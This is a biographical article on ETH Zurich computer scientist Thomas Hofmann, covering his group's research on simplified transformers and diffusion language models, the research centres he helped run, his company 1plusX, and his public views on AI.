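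### A doctoral student, and a simpler transformer

Sidak Pal Singh worked on the theoretical questions Hofmann had raised in the interview. Singh's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists Hofmann and Bernhard Schölkopf as advisers for his doctorate in the Center for Learning Systems program. The doctorate is on how the arrangement of a network's parameters affects what it can generalize. In 2021 Singh, Gregor Bachmann and Hofmann published a paper on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of a network's error as its weights change. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025), on the Hessians of full transformers, cites that paper.

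The transformer is the network design behind most current language models, and it consists of identical blocks stacked one after another. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a small network, the MLP, which processes each token separately. In the standard version,

X̂ = X + MHA(Norm(X))

X_out = X̂ + MLP(Norm(X̂))

where X holds the tokens' representations, MHA is attention and Norm rescales its input. The "X +" and "X̂ +" are skip connections, which carry the input past each part unchanged. Small changes to this arrangement can slow training badly or prevent it altogether, and nobody fully understood which components were necessary. Bobby He, then also in the ETH department, and Hofmann tried removing them one at a time. The results are in He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*.

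Removing the skip connection around attention causes rank collapse. The representations of different tokens become so alike in deep layers that the network can no longer separate them. He had already found a way round this with other colleagues, but the resulting networks trained much more slowly. He and Hofmann began with a related fix, which replaces the attention matrix A with

αI + βA − γC

I is the identity matrix, and C is a fixed matrix equal to A's initial value. Because α, β and γ all start at 1, the last two terms cancel at first, so each token takes information only from itself. The model learns to combine information from different tokens during training.

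The lost speed depended on two other matrices in the attention part, the value and projection weights. Keeping them close to their starting values recovered much of the speed, and starting them at the identity matrix helped further. He and Hofmann then fixed them at the identity, which is the same as deleting them, and so removed half the parameters in the attention part. Finally, they ran attention and the MLP side by side, which allowed them to remove the remaining skip connections.

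In a block of width d with a typical MLP, attention has 4d² weights and the MLP has 8d², so deleting two d × d matrices saves 2d² out of 12d², or one sixth. The saving over a whole model is slightly smaller because some parameters lie outside the blocks. He and Hofmann reported 15% fewer parameters and 16% faster processing, with no loss of progress per training step.

Their main test model had 18 blocks of width 768 and learned to predict computer code. They also tried deeper models, longer training and BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. The removal of normalization is the least well supported. In their abstract, He and Hofmann list it among the parts that can go without slowing training, but they omit it from the corresponding list in their introduction. They conceded that theory alone would not have led them to the final design, since it describes a network only at the start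 of training.

### Language models that revise their text

The group's newest work is on how language models produce text. Most models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time from left to right and cannot go back to change a token that later turns out to be wrong. A diffusion language model learns to reverse a process that gradually destroys a text. To write, it starts from pure noise and cleans up the whole passage over a number of steps, often filling in several tokens at once.

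The usual noise is masking, which replaces tokens with blanks. But a model that has only ever filled blanks treats every visible token as correct, so its own mistakes stay in the text. The alternative, uniform noise, replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. The model then has to work out which tokens are wrong as well as what should be there. The two kinds come together in work by von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*. Dimitri von Rütte, Janis Fluri and Yuhui Ding were members of Hofmann's lab, and Schölkopf and Antonio Orvieto took part from Tübingen. The probability of each possible token at time t is

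q_t = α_t x + (1 − α_t) π_t

where x puts all the probability on the original token and π_t is any mixture of noise that changes smoothly over time. In one of their settings, halfway through the process, 40% of tokens are intact, 40% are blank and 20% are random.

Random tokens make the task harder. For models with 110 million parameters, perplexity rose from 24.36 with masking alone to 28.22 with 20% random noise. Part of the problem was that the training objective gave enormous weight to texts with almost no noise or almost only noise, from which a model learns little. After von Rütte and colleagues reduced those weights and made one smaller change, perplexity was 23.05 with masking alone and 24.38 with 20% random noise.

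With longer training, their best masking-only model reached 22.29, but an autoregressive model trained on the same amount of text reached 16.11. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. On seven standard tests of language understanding, the best small diffusion model averaged 39.3% and the autoregressive one 41.0%. Von Rütte and colleagues describe that gap as less than one percentage point, but the difference between their averages is 1.7 points.

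The random noise made self-correction possible. The finished text goes back into the model, which predicts a token for every position. The procedure accepts the prediction to which the model assigns the highest probability among those that differ from the text, then repeats until nothing changes. In one sample, this replaced "France" with "Mexico" in a sentence about the country whose largest city is Mexico City.

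Von Rütte and colleagues scored the results by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text was to a stronger model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. Self-correction changed up to 10% of tokens and improved perplexity by up to 55%. Models trained only on masks changed just as many tokens with almost no benefit, which is good evidence that the random noise is responsible for the improvement. Extra rounds of ordinary denoising stopped improving the text at a perplexity of about 200, while self-correction brought it below 100.

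More predictable text is not necessarily more accurate, however, and von Rütte and colleagues acknowledged that the measure has many flaws. In *Sumi* (2026), another group tested a model that uses only uniform noise, giving it up to seven extra passes over its finished answers. Between 58% and 100% of the revision steps overwrote a token, but most of these changes were later reversed. At most 1% of the final tokens differed from the first pass, and accuracy did not change on any task. The extra passes used ordinary denoising rather than the Zurich procedure, so they do not refute the 2025 result, but they show that the ability to revise does not necessarily produce better answers. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) argues that the Zurich model's ability to correct itself is limited when there are few steps, because it still turns some tokens back into blanks while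 writing. It proposes learning corrections from uniform noise alone.

### Does the method scale?

In December 2025 the group asked whether the disadvantage of random noise shrinks as models grow. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained models of 25 million to 570 million parameters in 510 runs, with five kinds of noise from pure masking to pure uniform. They then estimated how best to divide a growing computing budget between a larger model and more training text. The table converts their exponents into the growth each implies when the budget rises 100-fold. Chinchilla is a 2022 study of autoregressive models.

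| | Exponent for model size | Model grows | Training text grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 0.566 | 13.6-fold | 7.4-fold |
| Mostly masking | 0.535 | 11.7-fold | 8.5-fold |
| Balanced | 0.534 | 11.7-fold | 8.6-fold |
| Mostly uniform | 0.573 | 14.0-fold | 7.1-fold |
| Uniform only | 0.589 | 15.1-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Chinchilla (autoregressive) | 0.49 | 9.5-fold | 10.5-fold |

Von Rütte and colleagues concluded that training with uniform noise needs less text, an advantage if computing power keeps growing faster than the supply of good training data. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. The exponents do not rise steadily with the share of uniform noise, and the error ranges for pure masking and pure uniform noise overlap. The studies they cite give estimates from 0.46 to 0.64 for autoregressive models, a wider range than that across all five kinds of noise.

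Their larger runs are more convincing. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with pure masking and pure uniform noise, and a 10-billion-parameter model with uniform noise, using hardware from a Google research program. Performance closely followed the predictions, even at 50 times the computing budget of the runs used to make them. The advantage of masking over uniform noise shrank from 3.2% to 1.7% as the budget rose 1,000-fold. For these models the group used a fairly standard transformer with extra normalization, not the simplified block of 2023.

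It is still unclear whether diffusion models can overtake autoregressive ones. The largest model follows the same trend as DeepSeek's autoregressive models, but they were trained on different data, and von Rütte and colleagues note that the scores are not directly comparable. Von Rütte seems confident in diffusion, judging by the title of a 2026 post, "Why diffusion language models are the future", which *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites.

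### Images and the censorship of art

Diffusion began as a method for images, and Hofmann has also worked on images. He wrote a paper with Enis Simsar and three others on LIME, a method for editing one part of a picture. *Overpainting* (2026) cites that paper.

His work with Piera Riccio and Nuria Oliver, through the research institute ELLIS Alicante, is about how image technology affects the people who use it. In 2022 they and three colleagues presented OpenFilter, which gives researchers access to the augmented-reality filters on social media. Two papers on nudity in art followed in 2024. *Exposed or Erased*, on how algorithms censor artistic nudity, appeared in May at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The second, which added Georgina Curto as a co-author, was for a September workshop in Milan and discussed AI moderation from the perspective of art.

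## Research centres, a second company and public statements on AI

Besides leading his own group, Hofmann has helped run the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems (CLS), a joint venture of ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Society, a large German organization for basic research. When the center opened with a ceremony in Tübingen on November 30, 2015, its co-directors were Hofmann and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

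### The Center for Learning Systems

ETH and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems had collaborated in a looser research network since 2013, according to the institute. The new center had €5 million for its first five years, half from each side. The Max Planck Society's *Learning at the Center* explains the scientific reasoning behind it. Learning programs of the time were limited to single tasks, so a method that recognized faces reliably was no help to a robot learning to walk over rough ground. People can apply what they learn in one task to another. Schölkopf wanted to understand how living things do this, and then build machines that could do the same.

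Much of Hofmann's job was to bring the Zurich side together. The Max Planck institute is a single organization, but the ETH researchers came from several departments, including computer science, electrical engineering, mechanical engineering and mathematics, and some would rarely have met otherwise. Joachim Buhmann, Hofmann's co-author from Bonn, was among the members by 2020. In his interview that year with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hofmann said one measure of the center's success was how many high-profile papers had authors from both sides. His group's 2025 paper on random noise in diffusion language models is an example. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists it in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, with Schölkopf and Hofmann as the last two authors.

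Hofmann also thought the centre helped both institutions compete for talent with companies such as Google and Amazon. The two sides overlapped, since Schölkopf's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a part-time post at Amazon from 2017 to 2023.

The center mainly trains doctoral students. Each has one adviser at ETH and one at a partner institute, spends a compulsory 12 months at the second location and receives the degree from ETH. In the central selection process for 2026 entry, longlisted applicants had to submit a 15-minute video about their research, and shortlisted applicants went to a two-day symposium in Tübingen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Application open for PhD positions in CLS*.

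In 2020 the partners extended the center until April 2025 and added another €5 million. The center then had 35 ETH professors, 16 Max Planck directors and group leaders, and 24 doctoral fellows, according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems extended by five years* (2020). Nearly 40 researchers had finished their doctoral training there.

The center continued after April 2025, and by that December it had 38 ETH professors, 23 Max Planck directors and group leaders and 40 doctoral fellows, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *ELLIS Institute Tübingen joins CLS as Associated Partner*. The number of fellows had grown by two thirds, while the number of ETH professors had hardly changed. In March 2026 the Max Planck Society's list of operating centers, *Aktuell laufende Max Planck Center*, still included it. Hofmann was still co-director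 in September 2021, but it is unclear who directs the center now.

That same month, the Max Planck Society made Hofmann and three other ETH professors Max Planck Fellows, each of whom would lead a second research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. The fellowships were initially to run until April 2025, according to the institute's *Leading ETH Zurich Scientists appointed Max Planck Fellows at MPI-IS* (2021). Hofmann named his group Coordinative Intelligence. Its premise was that intelligence emerges when individuals coordinate and communicate. The institute's *Coordinative Intelligence Group Max Planck Fellow Group* describes a plan to model the origins of human intelligence mathematically, drawing on evolutionary anthropology and psychology, and to use the results to design artificial systems.

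By April 2026 the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems no longer listed Hofmann's group among its research groups. It still listed Interactive Learning, the group that Andreas Krause, another ETH computer scientist, had received in the same round. Hofmann's fellowship has therefore probably ended.

### The ETH AI Center and ELLIS

Krause also became chairman of the ETH AI Center, ETH Zurich's central hub for AI research, which opened in October 2020. ELLIS's *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020) names the entrepreneur Alexander Ilic as the centre's executive director and reports a core of 29 professors from seven departments. By late 2025 the centre had more than 120 professorships from all sixteen departments.

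Hofmann's documented connection to it is slight. In June 2020, when ETH was still setting it up, he said its organizers were benefiting from the experience of CLS. The opening announcement does not mention him. It includes so many professors that he may well be a member, but there is no evidence that he has held an office there.

Hofmann is a Fellow of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of AI researchers across Europe organized in local units. According to ELLIS's *Unit Zurich*, the Zurich unit dates from September 15, 2020 and operates through the ETH AI Center. Krause was its head in 2021. ELLIS Alicante, the Spanish institute where Hofmann worked on the censorship of art, lists him as an associate scientist.

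In the 2020 interview, Hofmann spoke of a "secret plan" to merge the various centers, perhaps into a Europe-wide ELLIS institute that would include both CLS and the ETH AI Center. He thought the greatest lasting success for CLS would be to become part of something bigger. He considered it too difficult to create a large institute from nothing, so he favored starting with several small ones.

That merger has not happened, and CLS remains a separate center with its own doctoral program. Schölkopf became scientific director of the new ELLIS Institute Tübingen in July 2023, and the institute joined CLS as an associated partner in December 2025. The institute's lead researchers can now join the CLS faculty and supervise doctoral students together with an ETH professor.

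### 1plusX

Hofmann co-founded his second company, 1plusX, in 2014, the year he moved from Google to ETH. His co-founders were Jürgen Galler, also formerly of Google, and Stephanie and Joachim Schoss, according to Startupticker's *New York based adtech company acquires 1plusX for 150 million*. 1plusX sold software to publishers and advertisers.

Online advertising had long relied on third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognize the same browser on many websites. 1plusX instead used first-party data, which a publisher collects from its own visitors. Its software used these data to profile the audience and the content in real time, so advertisers could choose whom to reach without tracking people across sites. The buyer's plans for the technology included lookalike modeling, in which a publisher starts with a group it knows something about, such as readers who have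 bought a particular car, and looks for other visitors who behave similarly.

The task resembles the recommendation problem for which Hofmann and Jan Puzicha adapted pLSA in 1999, but there is no evidence that 1plusX used that model.

TripleLift, an advertising technology company in New York, bought 1plusX in March 2022 for $150 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited by Startupticker. The price was close to what OpenText had paid for Recommind. 1plusX had 58 employees and dozens of publishers as customers, including Fox, Hearst and Le Figaro. The German publisher Axel Springer was both a customer and an earlier investor, according to AdExchanger's *TripleLift snags 1plusX for 150 million its first ever acquisition*. Vista Equity Partners, a private equity firm, had owned TripleLift since April 2021.

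In an email announcing the purchase to its staff, TripleLift (2022) called the product "privacy-centric" and based on consent. A buyer can be expected to praise what it has bought, and the description is only partly reassuring. Doing without third-party cookies limits how far a company can follow people around the web, but the software was still meant to infer more about visitors than the publisher already knew.

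The email gives Hofmann's title as chief science officer, misspells his name "Hoffmann" and assigns him to TripleLift's senior vice president of technology. It is unclear how long he stayed. ELLIS Alicante's undated profile describes him as still chief scientist and a board member of 1plusX. The profile probably predates March 2022, because it mentions the sale of Recommind but not the sale of 1plusX.

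### Present posts

As of December 2026, Hofmann is professor of data analytics at ETH Zurich, heads its Data Analytics Lab and is a member of the CLS faculty. He was among the Zurich professors taking students for 2026, and an incoming student's page, shlomolibo's *About Me*, lists him as the main adviser together with T. Konstantin Rusch of the Max Planck institute. An undated profile also lists him as an ELLIS Fellow and an associate scientist at ELLIS Alicante. It is unconfirmed whether he is still co-director of CLS or has any role at 1plusX.

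### Correlation and cause

In June 2020, Hofmann complained that researchers train huge models without knowing why they work. In particular, he said that models often make predictions from statistical correlations in observational data and do not capture what causes what. He thought that models would have to take causes into account to become more transferable, reliable and transparent. This had been one of the center's aims since 2015, and it is one of Schölkopf's specialties.

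Suppose a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease. A drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 patients who receive the drug, 33 (32 severe and 1 mild) die, compared with 18 (10 severe and 8 mild) of the 100 who do not. A model trained only on treatment and outcome will associate the drug with a higher risk of death, even though the drug lowers that risk in both groups.

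That prediction is correct for this hospital, but it fails when doctors change how they treat patients. At a second hospital with the same mix of patients, where everyone receives the drug, 45 of 200 would die, or 22.5%, and the model would predict 33%. This is what Hofmann meant by transferable. Recording how ill each patient was would solve the problem here, but someone has to know that severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, which no one can tell from the death rates alone.

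### Truth, experience and the pleasure of programming

In 2023, when ChatGPT was still new, Hofmann spoke about language models for a wider audience in *Being human*, an article in that year's third issue of ETH's magazine, Globe. He was impressed by how fast generative AI was developing, but thought other forms of automation probably added even more value.

Hofmann's main reservation about language models was their reliability. They learn from a wide variety of texts, including novels, which help them learn grammar and spelling but are a poor source of facts. He said that the models still could not distinguish true statements from false ones.

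The conclusion depends less on fiction than he implied. A model can learn to recognize a novel from its wording, much as pLSA could use the surrounding words to determine whether "segment" referred to an image or to speech. But a false news report can be written in the same style as a true one, so a model trained on no fiction at all would still have trouble with facts. His "still" refers to the models of 2023 and is not a judgment on those of 2026.

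In the same article, Gudela Grote, a work psychologist at ETH, raised a practical problem related to Hofmann's 2020 complaint. She said that quality assurance requires someone to certify a technical system, which is almost impossible if nobody knows how the system arrived at its results.

Hofmann had mixed views on AI's effect on programming. In a fraction of a second, a model could produce code that might take him ten hours to write perfectly, which would free his time for other things. But people who used to enjoy a full day of programming would not be very happy about it. This concern is separate from the fear of losing a job, because people could keep their jobs but no longer do the part they enjoyed.

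He also thought it made a big difference whether a person or an AI had written a text, because people express feelings and experiences through language, and AI has no such experience to draw on, however well it writes. Hofmann, who became interested in philosophy as a student, wondered in the same article whether intelligence and being have to be tied to living matter such as a brain, but left the question open.

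These two positions are compatible, because a system might be intelligent without having experiences, and the lack of experience in the AI of 2023 does not show that only living things could ever have it. Hofmann seems not to have thought that intelligence had to be biological, since the plan for his Coordinative Intelligence group was to use the origins of human intelligence as a model for building technical systems. The plan did not cover whether such systems would feel anything.

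Hofmann did not discuss the regulation of AI in either text, or the possibility that it could cause a catastrophe.

### A Swiss center or a European network

Asked in the 2020 interview whether Switzerland needed a national AI initiative, Hofmann said it should combine its existing strong centers and use them to contribute to a European network, rather than found a national center. Given the scale of competition from the United States and China, he expected European countries to have little success unless they thought beyond their borders. He thought Switzerland could gain visibility and considerable influence as part of a larger effort.

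Switzerland now has a national effort, the Swiss AI Initiative, whose structure partly matches what Hofmann recommended. It is a partnership between the existing AI centers of ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal university in Lausanne. As of July 2026, its steering committee had three voting members from each center, according to the initiative's *Organization*. Hofmann was not on the committee. The initiative awards research grants and gives recipients access to Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, according to its *Swiss AI Members*.

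Researchers at the two universities and their partners used Alps to train Apertus, a language model they launched in September 2025. By September 2026 it had reached version 1.5. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that the developers publish its source code and document its training data, so others can inspect and adapt it. They trained it on publicly available data and respect websites' opt-outs, even retroactively. This openness helps with part of the problem Hofmann described in 2020, because outsiders can check what went into the model, but it does not by itself explain why the model gives a particular answer.

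He had also said that universities could not compete with large companies in commercial applications. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo, which made the model available to tens of millions of people. This gives the researchers feedback from everyday use for the first time, which Google's engineers already had when Hofmann worked there. Proton encrypts the conversations and passes on only the anonymized feedback that users choose to give, and those users may not be typical of everyone using the model.
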